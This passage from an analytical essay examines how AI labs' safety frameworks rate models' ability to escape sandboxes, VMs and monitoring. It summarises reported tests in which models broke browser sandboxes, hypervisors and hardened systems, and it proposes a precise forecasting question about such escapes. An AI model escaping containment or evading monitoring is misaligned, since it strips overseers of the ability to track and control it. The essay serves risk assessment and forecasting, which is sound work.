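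A single zero-day escape by an unaided AI system would almost certainly meet the High threshold. A related reason the framework gives for concern at that level is that a model that could bypass its sandbox or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. One escape would not meet the first Critical condition, which requires exploits of "all severity levels" across many systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the related GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU and KVM. Anyone waiting for a Critical rating as the sign that hypervisors were at risk would have learned of the risk only after the first public escape.

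The evidence for Astra's rating includes no hypervisor escape. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra had the source code of each target and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

In the first test, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, using previously unknown flaws. Experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted its exploit to that release in another 12 hours. In the second test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI has not named either product. The second result is closer to a container escape, but a container's filter might block the route Astra used.

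OpenAI also built a test called Sandbox Bench from software similar to what it uses in its own systems, and 21 of the test's 22 flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes. Unlike runc, these runtimes execute code inside a container, so an attacker who broke one would still have to get past OpenAI's containers and virtual machines to reach the host.

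Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests of Astra. Whether Astra meets the Critical definition therefore depends on what "hardened" and "many" mean, and OpenAI gives no number for either. The published tests show that Astra can break some well-protected software by itself, but the claim that it can break many such systems is largely OpenAI's own judgement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold by harm relative to a world without generative AI. An escape demonstrated in a laboratory might not count, but one that criminals could use against a large cloud might. Google also sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the main one. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the main one.

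Google's framework recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach the cyber threshold, on the grounds that automated defence and adaptation by society could limit the damage. This is another implicit forecast, and the patching record gives it mixed support. Linux kernel developers have kept up with reported flaws, but many volunteer projects have not.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) contrasts this with the company's August risk report, in which hacking ability was the largest single cause of changes. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it publishes to comply with a California law. Under the main policy, an escape would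 matter mostly as evidence about misalignment, because a model that can leave its sandbox has more opportunity for sabotage.

### How to write a question that can be settled

A question about escapes should describe the event itself rather than rely on a company's rating, and its writer should test the wording against near misses. The 2025 survey asked about OpenAI's rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question had no answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, but the order did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

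One possible question is "Will an AI system, without human guidance, escape from a fully patched Firecracker microVM in at least 5 of 10 attempts begun by 31 December 2027 and costing no more than $10,000 each, according to a report published by 30 June 2028?" The cases of 2026 show why each condition needs a definition.

| Condition | Definition | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Firecracker in its recommended production setup, including the jailer. Success means running a command on the host; a crash or memory leak does not count. | PwnEscape leaked memory from a live service but took over a host only in a lab |
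| Patch state | Newest stable versions of Firecracker and the host kernel, and no flaw used has a public fix when the attempt starts | Debian 12 lacked existing fixes when GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped |
| Human help | People may write one opening instruction and restart crashed machines | Experts directed GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the PwnEscape research |
| Budget | All model fees at list prices, including those for abandoned approaches | Trail of Bits did not publish the cost of its escape |
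| Reliability | Ten attempts announced in advance, each starting without notes from the others, with every result published | Public escapes are single successes after an unknown number of failures |
| Disclosure delay | Six months between the last permitted attempt and the last permitted report | Attackers probably had an ESXi exploit for 13 months before the patch |

Requiring at least five successes in ten attempts is a reasonable test of reliability. A system with a 20% success rate would pass about 3% of the time, while one with an 80% success rate would pass more than 99% of the time.

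The question should also state whether the agent can practice on a copy of the host or has only one try, starting inside the guest. Each case should have its own question because the probabilities could be very different.

No case described publicly in enough detail to check would have met these conditions by December 2026. Trail of Bits' third attempt would fail the conditions on patch state and reliability, even with QEMU and KVM as the target.

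Secrecy lowers the chance of a "yes" even if the event happens:

*chance of "yes" = chance of the event × chance that a qualifying report appears in time*

Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely, and that a qualifying report would follow in 40% of cases, should answer 20%. A reader who takes that 20% as the chance of an escape will greatly underestimate it. The chance of a qualifying report may be small, since few organisations have a reason to pay for ten attempts and publish the failures. A sponsor could largely remove this problem by commissioning the ten attempts in advance from a body such as AISI, for at most $100,000 in model fees.

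Asking forecasters several versions of a question that differ in one condition would show what they think the main obstacle is. For example, if allowing expert guidance raised the median forecast from 20% to 60%, that would suggest forecasters expect AI systems to have the necessary technical skill before they can direct the research themselves.
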